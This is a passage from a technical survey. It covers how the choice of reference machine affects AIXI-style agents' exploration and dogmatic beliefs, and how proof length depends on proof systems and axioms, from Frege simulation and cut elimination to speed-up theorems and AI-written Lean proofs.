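Let U′ be identical to U, except that before its k-th output it spends k steps searching for a contradiction in PA. If it finds one, it outputs 2, an impossible value that would make every program fail the check. If PA is consistent, the search never succeeds, so U′ and U give the same output on every input, and all description lengths and prior probabilities are the same.

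PA can prove that the two machines agree for any particular k, but it can't prove that they agree for all k. It can prove that if the search ever finds a contradiction, no program passes the check. A proof in PA that some program passes would therefore yield a proof that the search never finds a contradiction, which amounts to Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, no such proof exists, so AIXItl has no verified programs, no matter how much time or proof length we allow. The argument works for any theory that can't prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on proofs can depend on how its machine is written down, even when the programs and their lengths stay the same.

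### Making the agent explore

One remedy for too little exploration is to add more, as Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does. It acts like AIXI until the information it expects to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, then explores for a whole effective horizon, which is the number of steps that carry nearly all of the discounted reward. With the discount factor of 0.99 above, 459 steps carry 99% of that reward.

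On U_dog, departing from π would reveal whether the environment contains a trap. At odds of 127 to 1, this provides about 0.07 bits of information on average. BayesExp lowers its threshold toward zero over time, so it eventually departs from π and discovers that there is no trap. Lattimore proved that BayesExp's average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whatever the prior, as long as the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

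The drawback is that BayesExp would also make the test if the trap were real. Leike and Hutter note that it must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can't stop after a few such tests either, because the environment may change later, as in the example with A and B. The optimality guarantee doesn't count being trapped as a failure, because every action is optimal once they all lead to the same reward of 0.

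Better exploration does not avoid this in general. Leike repeats Hutter's example of two environments. In the first, one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and in the second the actions are swapped. An agent whose first action is fixed gets nothing in one of the environments, and an agent that chooses at random has at least a 50% chance of getting nothing in one of them. The example does not depend on a machine, but the agent needs a prior to decide which environment to give more weight.

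Thompson sampling explores by drawing one environment at random according to the agent's current weights, following the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then drawing again. On U_dog, the agent would draw an ordinary environment about once in 128 draws. With a horizon of 459 steps, about 59,000 steps would pass on average before it acted on such a draw. It would then depart from π if the environment it drew favoured another action. Leike proves that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling shrinks to zero in every environment that the prior gives positive weight, with no condition on the discounting.

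Thompson sampling can be wasteful even where nothing is dangerous. Leike compares it with a Bayesian agent in an environment with one reliable lever, which gives a reward slightly below 1, and n other levers, exactly one of which gives 1 while the rest give 0. If n is 1,000, the reliable lever gives 0.999 and there are 1,000 steps, the Bayesian agent stays with the reliable lever and loses a total of 1 compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling converges to the best lever, but it tries about 500 levers before finding it and so loses about 500.

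Operators could also take over at the start and make the agent try many different actions before it chooses for itself. This works well against U_dog, because a single forced departure from π followed by any positive reward rules out every trapped environment. It works less well if the trap punishes only departures after step 1,000,000. The trapped and ordinary mixtures then make the same predictions throughout a learning phase of 100,000 steps, so the weight of 127/128 does not change, and the interpreter that runs U's programs still takes only seven bits.

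Leike discusses a theorem of Hutter's that supports a learning phase in principle, because a Bayesian agent can learn to act optimally on a history produced by a sufficiently exploratory policy. But the agent can't tell when it has explored enough, since checking would require knowing the true environment. The operators can't tell either, and they must also decide which actions are too dangerous to try.

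### Shorter horizons and safer environments

Threats of future punishment don't affect an agent that cares about only the next reward. With a horizon of one step, AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences. When its dogma prescribes a guess that AIXI knows is wrong, obeying would earn 0 immediately, so AIXI loses nothing by guessing differently. Its first correct guess then shows that the trap does not exist.

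This doesn't help with a lever that gives a reward of 0.02 on every pull. Following the dogma still yields 0.02 immediately, while the expected reward from any other lever under U_dog's prior is at most 0.008. An agent with a horizon of one step also can't give up a small reward now for a larger one later, which rules out most of what we would call planning.

Another option is to consider fewer environments. One well-studied class contains environments with finitely many states, where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and no action permanently cuts the agent off from any state. Hutter proved that if the effective horizon grows without limit, a Bayesian agent with any positive prior over this class learns to act optimally. Exploring the whole environment takes a limited number of steps, which become a negligible part of the growing horizon. Leike warns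 that with a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in this class.

In a wider class of environments, where the harm from past mistakes fades with time, Thompson sampling's average loss per step relative to the best policy is guaranteed to go to zero under suitable discounting. For both classes, the choice of prior stops mattering in the long run because the assumptions exclude irreversible mistakes. AIXI, however, was meant to cover every computable environment, including those where such mistakes are possible. An agent that makes these assumptions in such an environment will treat an irreversible mistake as a recoverable experiment.

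### Agents that model themselves

AIXI treats its own policy as outside the environment, which causes difficulties when other agents in the environment predict AIXI's actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents without this separation. Each agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent evaluates an action by working out what to expect given that it takes that action.

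A universe that contains such an agent is normally too hard to compute to be one of the agent's own hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues therefore give the programs access to an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the predictor's own probabilities. They prove that a consistent oracle exists for every universal prior that a program can approximate from below, and so for every reference machine. The predictor converges to the truth with probability one in every universe whose programs use the same oracle and stay within a limit on how often they consult it. But all agents that use the same oracle must share its prior, and it isn't clear whether a given prior has only one such predictor. An older type of oracle allows different priors but treats programs that never halt in an arbitrary way.

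Another of their theorems also holds on every machine. It concerns how similar an agent's policy is to its environment, which may contain other agents. The measure of similarity is the logarithm of the universe's weight divided by the product of the weights of the policy and the environment. Roughly, this is

K_U(policy) + K_U(environment) − K_U(universe), up to a constant.

If the agent and an opponent both rely on the same 1,000-bit routine, a program for the universe needs to contain it only once, so the similarity is about 1,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every reference machine and any number we choose, some pair of policy and environment has a similarity greater than that number. The rough formula suggests why. Changing the machine shifts each of the three lengths by a bounded amount, so a similarity that is unbounded on one machine is unbounded on all of them. For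 a particular pair, though, the shift can be larger than the similarity.

The choice of machine can change what an agent does when the agent treats its own choice as evidence about what others will do. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever it makes. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so the agent cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If the odds that the choices match are 4 to 1, q is 0.8 and the agent cooperates. A machine that needs one more bit to describe the universes where the choices match halves the odds to 2 to 1, so q falls to 0.67 and the agent defects. The theorem guarantees that some similarity enters the prior on every machine,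 but not that it is enough to produce cooperation in a given game.

Dogmatic beliefs remain possible too. Meulemans and colleagues construct a reference machine and a computable environment in which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never settles on the best policy, even as judged by its own beliefs. Agents that plan further and further ahead, with ever smaller errors, avoid this failure, but their beliefs may still be wrong about actions they haven't tried. For any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that are consistent with everything the agents observe and make each policy seem optimal to the agent that follows it.

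An agent's dogma may be harder to escape if the agent models itself. AIXI on U_dog avoids departing from π because of what it predicts the environment will do in response. An embedded agent can also treat its own departure as evidence that it is in a low-reward universe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to such agents, but they warn that random exploration could incapacitate an agent. They leave safe exploration as an open problem.

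## How does proof length depend on the rules of proof?

Changing the reference machine changes the programs that describe objects, but not the objects themselves. The corresponding change for proofs is to replace the rules of inference or the notation while keeping the same theorems. Adding axioms is a different kind of change because it usually adds theorems.

The simplest setting is propositional logic, whose formulas combine true-or-false variables with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". Its theorems are the tautologies, the formulas that are true whatever values the variables have. Any two complete proof systems for this logic prove the same theorems and can differ only in how long the proofs are.

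### Translating one set of rules into another

Most textbook calculi for propositional logic are Frege systems, named after the logician Gottlob Frege. A Frege system has finitely many connectives and finitely many rules, such as modus ponens, and any formulas may replace the letters in a rule. An axiom scheme counts as a rule without premises. The rules must never lead from truths to a falsehood and must be strong enough to derive everything that follows logically from given premises.

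One proof system might have a chain rule, which infers A → C ("if A then C") from A → B and B → C. Another might lack this rule but have modus ponens and the axiom scheme (A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C)). Wherever a proof in the first system uses the chain rule, a proof in the second can state the axiom and apply modus ponens twice, which takes three lines instead of one, however long A, B and C are. The first system has only finitely many rules, so there is a maximum number of lines needed to replace any one of them, and the whole proof grows by at most a constant factor.

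Translation takes more work if the connectives differ. A system without "if and only if" can express "A if and only if B" as "(A and B) or (not A and not B)", which contains both A and B twice. Thirty nested connectives of this kind would make the formula about a billion times longer. To avoid this, one can first rearrange a formula of length n so that its connectives are nested only about c log₂ n deep, for some constant c. Doubling at every level then multiplies the length by only n^c.

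A system P₂ polynomially simulates P₁ if there is a polynomial p such that every theorem with a P₁ proof of n symbols has a P₂ proof of at most p(n) symbols. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved in the 1970s that any two Frege systems F₁ and F₂ polynomially simulate each other. In the notation of Pudlak,

‖A‖ in F₂ ≤ p(‖A‖ in F₁) for every tautology A.

This is the nearest thing to an invariance theorem for proofs. The polynomial p depends on the two systems but not on the theorem, just as the interpreter constant depends on the two machines but not on the string. The bound is weaker because translation can add length every time the proof uses a rule, while an interpreter adds its length to a program only once.

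Which of two theorems has the shorter proof can depend on the proof system. Suppose that translating proofs between two systems, in either direction, lengthens them by a factor of at most 10. The two theorems are then sure to keep their order only if the shortest proof of one is more than 100 times as long as that of the other. But the choice of Frege system does not affect whether the shortest proofs of a family of tautologies grow polynomially or exponentially.

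### Lines, trees and abbreviations

Counting lines instead of symbols can change which systems are equivalent. Pudlak gives an example using the substitution rule, which lets us replace a variable throughout a proved formula with any other formula. The theorem is "p or not p" with 2ⁿ negations in front. An ordinary Frege system needs a number of lines proportional to 2ⁿ, but with substitution, the number of lines can be proportional to n. Once we have proved q → ¬…¬q, with m negations, we can substitute ¬…¬q for q and chain the two implications, which doubles the number of negations in a fixed number of lines. For n = 20, twenty rounds of doubling produce about a million negations. Counting symbols hides this advantage, because the theorem alone has over a million symbols.

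Krajíček's *On the Number of Steps in Proofs* (1989) also measures a proof's depth, which is how deeply connectives and quantifiers are nested in its formulas. It shows that if a theorem has a k-line proof, then it has a k-line proof whose depth exceeds the theorem's own by at most a constant times k.

In first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", the number of lines in a proof does not limit the size of its terms, which are expressions such as (x + y) + 1 that name objects. *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs* (Krajíček and Pudlák, 1988) gives very different upper bounds on proof size for languages with and without function symbols such as +. Without function symbols, a theorem of m symbols that has a k-line proof also has a proof with at most 2^(m + ck) symbols, for some constant c. With them, the upper bound is a tower of exponentials whose height grows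 with k + m.

Counting lines instead of symbols also makes it harder to find out whether a short proof exists. A search through all strings up to a given length will find any proof with that many symbols or fewer, but Samuel Buss proved that, for one standard type of first-order calculus, no algorithm can decide in general whether a theorem has a proof of at most n lines. Georg Kreisel conjectured that if PA proves that 0 has some property, that 1 has it, and so on, each in at most k lines, then PA also proves that every number has the property. The conjecture is unsolved, and Pudlak remarks that the answer seems to depend on how one formalises PA.

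Proof length also depends on what counts as a line. In *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo*, Burel argues that proving 2 + 2 = 4 should take one step, in which the proof checker does the sum. He studies systems that leave calculations out of the line count, provided a computer can check them in polynomial time. Even with very simple calculation rules, there are families of theorems that can all be proved within a fixed number of lines, but the number of lines needed grows without limit if axioms replace those rules.

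In 1994 Krajíček found a way to convert a proof into a tree without the exponential growth that comes from copying lemmas. His conversion replaces the lines A₁, A₂, A₃ of a proof with A₁, then "A₁ and A₂", then "A₁ and A₂ and A₃". Each new line contains everything proved so far, so the next one follows from it alone and no line is needed as a premise twice. For a proof with 1,000 lines of 100 symbols each, the new lines contain about 50 million symbols in total. The short proofs that connect them add more, but the growth is polynomial.

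This conversion relies on very long lines. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (de Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a limit on line length, tree-shaped Frege proofs of some formulas need more than polynomially many lines.

Abbreviations may make a larger difference. Extension Frege systems allow a proof to introduce a new variable as a name for any formula. Replacing every name with the formula it stands for leaves the number of lines unchanged but can make the lines much longer. Conversely, naming the relevant parts of each formula keeps all the lines short. The minimum number of symbols in an extension Frege proof is therefore polynomially related to the minimum number of lines in an ordinary Frege proof. Measured in symbols, the substitution rule is as powerful as abbreviation, up to a polynomial. Whether ordinary Frege systems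 can simulate either of them is unknown, and Pudlak conjectures that they cannot.

### Where translation fails

The pigeonhole principle states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. To write it in propositional logic, let the variable p_ij mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. A proof starts from the assumption that the pigeons do fit and derives a contradiction. The assumption consists of two kinds of statement. For each pigeon, there is a statement that it sits in some hole, and for each hole and each pair of pigeons, there is a statement that the two do not both sit in that hole. With 10 holes, there are 11 statements of the first kind and 550 of the second.

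Resolution, a proof system common in automated theorem proving, works only with clauses, which are variables and negated variables joined by "or". From "C or x" and "D or not x" it infers "C or D". A refutation is a derivation of the empty clause, which is a contradiction. Resolution can refute every contradictory set of clauses, but some refutations are very long. The pigeonhole clauses encode the false claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of their shortest resolution refutations grows exponentially with n.

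Pudlak proves a bound of this kind with a technique of Miklós Ajtai. With a million holes, for example, the proof places pigeons in holes at random until 100 holes and 101 pigeons are left, and simplifies every clause accordingly. Most clauses then depend on only a few of the remaining pigeons and holes. In general, with n^(1/3) holes left, the chance that a given clause still depends on a third of that number or more is at most 2^(−εn^(1/3)), for some fixed ε > 0. If the refutation has fewer than 2^(εn^(1/3)) clauses, some placement therefore leaves every clause depending on fewer than a third of that number.

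Each resolution step involves three clauses, which together concern fewer than 100 pigeons and holes. Because this few can always be matched without conflict, no single step can show that the pigeons don't fit. Every clause in the refutation must therefore hold for all seatings of the pigeons and holes it concerns. The empty clause holds for none, so such a short refutation cannot exist.

Cook and Reckhow had already found a polynomial proof that uses abbreviations. Move the pigeon in the last hole, if there is one, to the hole of the last pigeon, and then remove the last pigeon and the last hole. The new seating has the definition

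q_ij = p_ij or (p_in and p_(n+1)j).

The first round of definitions places n pigeons in n − 1 holes, and further rounds lead to two pigeons in one hole. Each definition mentions three earlier variables, so writing the definitions out in full triples the length of the formulas in every round. With 20 holes, the formulas of the last round would contain more than a billion variables. In 1987, Buss found polynomial-size proofs in ordinary Frege systems that need no abbreviations. His proofs use formulas that count in binary to show that n + 1 pigeons would have to occupy at most n holes.

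Resolution and Frege systems can thus prove the same facts about clauses, but translating Frege proofs into resolution can make them more than polynomially longer. The pigeonhole principle also needs exponentially long proofs in Frege systems that limit the nesting of "and" and "or" to a fixed depth. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) shows that the associative law of multiplication is also hard for resolution and these bounded-depth systems. It adapts a lower bound that Johan Håstad proved for one set of rules. His argument works for any sound rules of constant size, so the bound holds for every choice of Frege rules.

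Results at a fixed depth do not always carry over to other rules so easily. Conneryd (2026), in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, studies bounded-depth systems that can also count modulo a prime, and so can express, for example, whether the number of true variables is even. He proves that random (log n)-CNF formulas need refutations of more than polynomial length at depth 2. He builds on a method by Pang that covered only one set of rules. Reckhow's translation to other rules adds depth, so using it would have lost the depth-2 result. Conneryd instead extended Pang's method directly to arbitrary rules.

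For greater depths, Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) still listed the corresponding problem as open on 5 December 2026. Unrestricted Frege systems can simulate all these systems, so a superpolynomial lower bound for Frege proofs would solve it. So nobody can yet prove that abbreviations ever shorten Frege proofs more than polynomially.

### Proofs without lemmas

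In first-order logic, restricting the rules can lengthen proofs far more than exponentially. The cut rule formalises the use of a lemma. It lets one conclude B after proving A and proving that B follows from A. The lemma A may be much more complicated than B. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that every first-order theorem also has a cut-free proof, in which every formula is part of the theorem, except that its terms may differ. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed that removing the cuts can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials.

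Pudlak's version uses a property I of numbers. The assumptions are that I holds for 0, that I holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x, and that addition and powers of two obey some simple laws. The goal is to prove that I holds for tₙ, where t₁ = 1 and each later term is 2 to the power of the one before. The first five terms are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and t₆ has 19,729 digits.

A proof with lemmas defines a second property I₁, which holds for x if, whenever I holds for a number y, it also holds for y + 2^x. I₁ holds for 0, because 2⁰ = 1. If I₁ holds for x, then adding 2^x twice shows that it holds for x + 1, because 2^x + 2^x = 2^(x+1). So I₁ satisfies the same two assumptions as I. Taking y = 0 also shows that if I₁ holds for x, then I holds for 2^x. Repeating the construction gives I₂, I₃ and so on, each adding one exponential. After n rounds, I holds for tₙ because Iₙ holds for 0. Each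 definition mentions the previous property twice, but an equivalent definition mentions it only once, so the length of the whole proof is polynomial in n.

A cut-free proof can't introduce I₁, because I₁ is not part of the theorem. It has to apply "if I holds for x, it holds for x + 1" to each number below tₙ separately. If it left out some number k, we could let I hold up to k and fail afterwards. Everything the proof used would still be true, but the conclusion would be false. A cut-free proof therefore has at least tₙ lines, which means 65,536 lines for n = 5 and more lines than anyone could write down for n = 6.

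Pudlak observes that the usual first-order systems fall into two groups. Systems that allow arbitrary lemmas, including Hilbert-style calculi and Gentzen's calculus with cuts, are polynomially equivalent. Cut-free calculi and their relatives form the other group, in which translating a proof from one system to another increases its length by at most a fixed number of exponentials. He finds it surprising that there are only two groups and asks whether a theorem could explain it.

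Whether proofs may use cuts even affects what it means for a theory to be consistent. Some weak theories of arithmetic cannot prove that 2^x exists for every x, and so cannot prove that cuts are removable. In such a theory, "there is no proof of a contradiction" and "there is no cut-free proof of a contradiction" are different claims, though Peano arithmetic can prove them equivalent.

### Is there an optimal proof system?

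Cook and Reckhow also defined a proof system much more broadly, as any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time and whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. The input is the proof and the output is the formula it proves, so even a proof in set theory that a formula is a tautology can count. In 1989, Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák asked whether any such system is optimal, meaning that it polynomially simulates all the others.

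An optimal system would do for proofs what a universal machine does for programs. We can't build one simply by letting a proof consist of a description of any system P followed by a proof in P, because P might accept formulas that aren't tautologies, and no algorithm can detect this in general. A universal machine avoids this problem because it doesn't have to check whether a program's output is correct. If we also required a proof in PA that P is sound, the resulting system would simulate every system that PA can prove sound, but possibly not the others.

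A stronger theory could verify more systems, which connects the question to the choice of axioms. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) develops this connection, which goes back to Krajíček and Pudlák. An optimal system exists if and only if there is a single theory S that can prove, for every consistent theory T in a certain class, that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, where the length of S's proof is polynomial in n.

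The question also matters for computational complexity. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. Cook and Reckhow proved that some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP = coNP. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) points out that if an optimal system exists, proving that NP and coNP differ only requires finding hard tautologies for that system.

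Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured that tautologies have no optimal proof system, according to *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, 2026). Jochen Messner proved in 1999 that some other sets have no optimal system, while every set in NP has one. Nobody knows whether any set outside NP has one. Egidy studies whether the absence of an optimal system would imply that a program could take any proof system and produce another that the first can't simulate. He constructs an oracle, a hypothetical source of extra information for all computations, relative to which there is neither an optimal system nor such a program. An argument that works with every oracle therefore can't prove the implication.

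AI systems solved several famous problems in complexity theory in late 2026, but as far as the published results show, they did not settle whether an optimal proof system exists. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results up to 7 October, contains no title about optimal proof systems. A proof that none exists would also show that NP and coNP differ, because any system with polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies would be optimal, and therefore that P and NP differ. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report of 25 November, describes the P versus NP question as still unsolved.

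### The length of actual proofs

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Both are available in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) gives the length of Anthropic's version as about 73,000 lines in 324 files, and 凤凰网 gives the length of OpenAI's as 440,000 lines.

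The two theorems differ slightly, but both state that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the logarithm of the required number grows at least as fast as (log n)^(4/3) in Anthropic's result and (log n)^(5/4) in OpenAI's. Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound with a sixth as many lines. Where the two results make the same assumptions, a short addition to Anthropic's proof would also prove OpenAI's bound, so OpenAI's theorem probably needs far fewer than 440,000 lines.

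Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that an AI-written proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of functions connected with prime numbers, takes 17.4 million lines of Lean. That is almost 240 times the length of Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof, but the shortest proofs of the two results may not differ by anything like this factor.

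A line of Lean can also stand for many lines of proof in the logician's sense. It can cite a library theorem, start an automatic search for a proof, or leave a long calculation to the checker. The number of lines depends on what the library already contains and on how the writer divides the text.

Like the sizes of Tromp's programs, these figures are upper bounds that a shorter proof could lower. Lower bounds are much harder to find. Pudlak wrote in 1998 that they existed only for artificial statements or for natural statements in very weak systems. The newer bounds for random formulas and for statements related to the pigeonhole principle also apply to restricted systems.

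## How much do stronger axioms shorten proofs?

Let T be a consistent theory that contains PA, and let G be the sentence "this sentence has no proof in T shorter than n symbols". Gödel's technique for self-reference turns G into a sentence of arithmetic for any number n.

Suppose G had a proof in T shorter than n symbols. T proves every true statement about the outcome of a finite check, so it would also prove that this short proof exists. But that is the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore G is true, and every proof of G in T has at least n symbols.

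G does have a proof in T. Only finitely many strings are shorter than n symbols, so one can write out in T a check that none of them is a proof of G. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and n = 1,000, this means checking more than 50⁹⁹⁹ strings.

T + Con(T) has a far shorter proof, because the argument that G is true needs only the assumption that T is consistent. The formal proof's length hardly depends on n, which appears in a few places as a binary numeral. For n = 10¹⁰⁰ the numeral has 333 digits, while a proof in T needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. This short proof isn't available in T because T doesn't prove Con(T).

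T does have a short proof that G is provable in T. If G is false, it has a proof shorter than n symbols, and if G is true, the finite check proves it. Rohit Parikh showed in 1971 that a sentence's shortest proof in PA can be longer, by any primitive recursive margin, than the shortest proof in PA that the sentence is provable. Primitive recursive functions include towers of exponentials and much more.

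Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked a version of the result about G in Lean. They measure a proof by its code number, which is roughly 2ⁿ for a proof of n symbols. For each number e, they construct a provable sentence whose proofs all have codes of at least supexp(e), which is calculated by starting with e and replacing the current value x with 2ˣ, e times. For e = 3, this bound is 2²⁵⁶, so any proof needs at least roughly 256 symbols. For e = 4, any proof needs at least roughly 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ symbols.

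### Any unprovable axiom will do

G refers to proofs in T, and its short proof uses Con(T). A theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, requires neither. Let A be a sentence such that T + not-A is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine which sentences it proves. Then no computable function f satisfies

‖B‖ in T ≤ f(‖B‖ in T + A) for every theorem B of T.

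Pudlak gives a short proof. Suppose there were such an f, which we can take to be increasing. For any sentence B, the sentence "A or B" has a short proof in T + A, because it follows from the axiom A. If A and B have 100 symbols each, that proof takes several hundred symbols. So if T proves "A or B", f limits the length of its shortest proof in T, and we can check every string up to that limit. But T proves "A or B" exactly when T + not-A proves B. So we would have an algorithm that determines what T + not-A proves, and by assumption there is none.

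Every consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic is undecidable. If PA doesn't prove A, then PA + not-A is consistent and hence undecidable, so by the theorem, adding A to PA makes the proofs of some theorems enormously shorter. This holds even if the new axiom is false, as the negation of Con(PA) is. The theorems whose proofs it shortens are still true, because PA proves them without it. Blum's theorem about programming languages in which every program halts is a similar result for programs.

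The theorem's proof guarantees speed-up only for some sentences of the form "A or B" in which the new axiom itself appears, without identifying any of them. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a new axiom helps with a particular problem. A number theorist who adopts Con(PA) as an axiom may find that it shortens none of the proofs they care about.

A computable bound does exist if the stronger theory S proves nothing new in the language of T. To compute the bound for a number n, we can list all proofs in S of at most n symbols whose conclusions are in T's language. There are finitely many, and T proves all their conclusions, so a search will find a proof in T of each one. The bound is the length of the longest proof found. For theories that contain basic arithmetic, speed-up therefore exceeds every computable function exactly when the stronger theory proves a new sentence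 in the old language. *Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups* (Royer, 1989) gives a more general criterion that also covers restricted sets of sentences.

### Gödel's claim about higher-order arithmetic

Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936. PA is first-order arithmetic, whose variables stand for numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds variables and axioms for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that moving up one order shortens infinitely many proofs by more than any given computable function, or "by an extraordinary amount" in the translation quoted in *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005).

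Gödel stated his claim without proof and measured proof length in lines. If we count symbols instead, the claim follows from the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, because each order proves the consistency of the one below. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, also credits Andrzej Mostowski with a 1952 proof for length in symbols.

That argument fails when proof length is counted in lines, because it relies on checking every proof up to a given length, and there can be infinitely many proofs with ten lines.

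Line counts are also easy to manipulate through the choice of axioms. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* describes a version of PA whose axioms are all the sentences "A and k = k" where k is the code number of an ordinary proof of A. A machine can recognise these axioms, and every theorem follows from one of them in the same small number of lines. This doesn't reduce the number of symbols, because Buss writes k as a string of k successor symbols, which is longer than the proof it encodes. Theorems about line counts therefore assume a schematic system, which has finitely many rules and axiom schemes.

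Parikh proved part of Gödel's claim in 1973 using the sentences "PA has no proof of a contradiction of size at most n". Second-order arithmetic proves that PA is consistent, and each of these sentences follows by substituting a value for n, so they all have proofs within some fixed number of lines. Parikh showed that PA has no such limit by proving a case of Kreisel's conjecture, which says that if PA can prove every A(n) in at most k lines, for some fixed k, then it can also prove "for all n, A(n)". If k lines were enough for all the sentences about contradictions, PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

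To prove this case, Parikh separated the structure of a proof from its formulas. A proof skeleton records which rule produces each line and which earlier lines the rule uses. Infinitely many proofs have k lines, but they share only finitely many skeletons. Parikh then had to determine for which n a given skeleton can be filled in with formulas to give a proof of A(n).

Suppose that, for some fixed k, every A(n) has a proof of at most k lines. Whether PA then proves that A holds for every number depends on its function symbols. Parikh's version of PA has only one, the successor symbol S, and expresses addition and multiplication as relations ("x, y and z stand in the sum relation"). Every term is then a row of S's followed by 0 or a variable. Substituting one term into another joins two rows, so their lengths add. Whether one can fill in a proof skeleton therefore becomes a question about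 sums of whole numbers, which belongs to Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition alone. That theory is complete and PA contains it, so PA can prove that every A(n) has a proof of at most k lines. These proofs need only formulas up to some fixed logical complexity, and PA can prove that the conclusions of such proofs are true. PA therefore proves that A holds for every number.

If + and × are function symbols, terms can branch, as in (x + y) × (z + 1), and substitution no longer reduces to adding lengths. Warren Goldfarb proved that, for function symbols in general, no algorithm can solve the resulting matching problems. Burel credits Krajíček (1989) with extending Parikh's result to all orders, and that extension also expressed addition and multiplication as relations.

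In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, Buss (1994) published the first known proof, for the usual language of arithmetic with + and ×, that moving up an order can shorten proofs by an unbounded number of lines. For each order, there is a fixed k such that infinitely many theorems have proofs of at most k lines in the next order up, but no fixed number of lines is enough to prove them all in the original order. Sentences about contradictions did not seem to work, so Buss used self-referential sentences whose meaning is that they need long proofs. He also gave a proof without self-reference.

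Buss said in a 2021 talk that it was still an open problem how many lines PA needs to prove that it has no contradiction with at most n lines. The answer depends on the formalisation. For example, the expected lower bound fails if we add as an axiom every true equation giving the sum or product of two numerals.

### Proving that there is no short contradiction

We have more precise results when we measure proof length in symbols. Con_T(n) is the statement that T cannot prove a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. Whether an optimal proof system exists depends on these finite consistency statements.

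Checking all strings of up to n symbols gives a proof of Con_T(n) whose length is exponential in n. Pudlák showed in 1986 that polynomial length is enough for PA, for the standard set theory ZF and for many theories with finitely many axioms. PA can't define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each n, a formula of length polynomial in n defines truth for formulas nested at most n deep. PA can then prove, for each size from 0 to n in turn, that proofs of that size contain only true lines. Since "0 = 1" isn't true, no proof of size up to n contains it.

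Harvey Friedman and Pudlak also proved that, for some ε > 0, every proof of Con_T(n) in T has more than n^ε symbols. In Buss's sketch of the proof, a sentence H states that H itself has no proof in T of at most n^δ symbols. If H had such a proof, T would also have a somewhat longer proof that this proof exists, and hence that H is false. If δ is small enough, the two proofs together would give a proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. T proves all this, so it has a short proof of "if Con_T(n), then H". A very short proof of Con_T(n) would then give a proof of H with at most n^δ symbols, which cannot exist.

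T + Con(T) proves Con_T(n) in about log n symbols by substituting n into the general statement, which is an exponential speed-up over T. The gap is larger for the towers tₙ from the cut-elimination example, because Con_T(tₙ) still takes only about log n symbols in T + Con(T) but at least (tₙ)^ε in T. The same argument works for any increasing computable function that T proves to have a value for every input, although functions that are slow to compute need a technical adjustment. This speed-up is weaker than the one Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem guarantees, but the sentences are explicit.

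### A curious inference and a theorem about trees

George Boolos published a striking example in 1987 that involves neither consistency nor self-reference. Writing x + 1 for the next object after x, and 2 for 1 + 1, the premises of his inference are:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
- D holds for 1, and if D holds for x, it holds for x + 1

The conclusion is that D holds for f(5, 5). For whole numbers, the equations give f(1, x) = 2x and f(2, x) = 2ˣ, while f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. Then f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

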